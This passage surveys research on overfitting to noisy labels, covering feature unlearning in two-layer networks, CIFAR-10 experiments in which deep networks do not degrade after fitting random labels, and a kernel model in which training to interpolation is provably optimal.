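- From a time of order m, the output weights become large, the training error goes to zero and the test error rises. The hidden weights turn away from the relevant direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

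To fit noise in this setting, the output weights must reach an average size of at least order √m. Gradient flow increases them slowly, so larger networks overfit later. The hidden weights adjust quickly and at each moment behave almost as if the output weights were fixed. If the output weights start at size √m, the delay disappears and the network learns little more than a linear approximation to the target.

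Most of this picture comes from an approximate calculation in the style of statistical physics, which treats the network's errors as Gaussian random functions. Its predictions agreed well with simulations of real networks. A rigorous result supports part of the picture. With small initial output weights and a bounded activation, the gap between test and training error stays small up to a time of order m^(1/4), where m is the number of neurons. For a network with 10,000 neurons, this time is of order 10, whereas overfitting begins at a time of order 10,000 in the approximate theory.

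Montanari and Urbani conclude that training to interpolation is generally worse than stopping earlier. Their analysis covers two-layer networks, and deeper networks seem to behave differently.

### Deep networks that do not get worse

In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) measured clean test error throughout training on CIFAR-10 images. The training set contained 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs with correct labels, and 1,400 cars with random labels, which made up 20% of the training set. The test images were new cats and dogs.

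With the squared loss, the result depended on the architecture. A convolutional network with random, untrained features and a trained two-layer network reached their lowest test error partway through training and then got worse as they fitted the cars. Larger networks with four or more layers reached their lowest test error only after fitting all the random labels, and their test error hardly rose afterwards. Since these larger networks did fit the noise, slow overfitting cannot be the whole explanation.

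Wrong labels on cars might be harmless because the test set contains no cars. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová therefore repeated the experiment with the random labels on cats and dogs, where about half the labels are correct by chance. The deeper networks again deteriorated less than the shallow ones, although under the squared loss some of the deeper ones had a final test error visibly higher than their best.

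The experiments closest to the margin theorems, by Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, used the logistic loss with randomly shifted and mirrored images. Five deep architectures, each with about 2.7 million parameters, fitted all the random labels. Their test error then stayed near its lowest value for up to 2,000 epochs while the training loss kept falling, so the raw margins were still growing. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not report normalised margins, and most of these networks had normalisation layers, which the margin theorems exclude. Runs of this length also cannot show what happens in the limit.

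Further runs with a residual network used different shares of random labels, from 0 to 80%, and different training set and batch sizes. The test error levelled off at very different values, but it never rose much after the network had fitted the random labels. Stopping early therefore brought little benefit in these image experiments, although wrong labels can still reduce accuracy throughout the run.

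### A kernel model in which interpolation is best

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also solved a model in which training to the end is provably best. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, and n and d grow in a fixed ratio. A fraction 1 − ε of the labels follow a linear rule, and the rest are set by coin tosses. A kernel method with a fixed kernel σ(x · x′/d), where σ is a smooth function, learns from these labels by gradient flow on the squared loss.

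In high dimension, such a kernel splits into two useful parts. One is proportional to the ordinary inner product x · x′ and learns the linear rule. The other responds only when x and x′ are the same input, so it can fit the label of a single training example with almost no effect elsewhere. Their relative strength is

b = (σ(1) − σ(0) − σ′(0)) / σ′(0).

At the end of training, the kernel method fits every label exactly. On fresh inputs, however, its predictions are those of linear ridge regression, which does not interpolate, with a penalty of size b. The best penalty for this task is

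b* = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1,

the ratio of the label variance that a linear function cannot explain to the variance that it can.

If b is smaller than b*, the final predictor has too little regularisation, and the test error reaches its minimum at a finite time and then rises. If b is at least b*, the test error falls until the predictor interpolates the training data. When b equals b*, this interpolating predictor has the lowest test error of any kernel in this family at any time. The value of b* does not depend on the ratio of n to d.

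For the Gaussian kernel, σ(q) = e^(−η(1 − q)), a larger η means a narrower kernel. With η = 2, b is about 2.2, and training to the end is best when at most 30% of the labels are random. With η = 1, b is about 0.72, and this threshold falls to about 4%. A narrower kernel is not always better, since it may regularise too much for the amount of noise.

The gain from stopping early can also be small. For a kernel with b ≈ 1.9, most of the gains mapped in the paper are about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. Stopping early never quite matches the best explicit penalty, because gradient flow fits some directions of the data faster than others, so no single stopping time reproduces ridge regression with penalty b*.

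This model is trained with the squared loss, so its endpoint is not a maximum-margin classifier. The closest known result for margins comes from Montanari and colleagues, who found that in wide networks with random hidden weights, the maximum-margin solution acts like a soft-margin linear classifier. This makes a similar threshold plausible for the logistic loss, but they analyse only the endpoint and do not compare it with earlier points in training. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how deep networks might acquire a favourable balance between the two parts, because the kernel in their model never changes during training.
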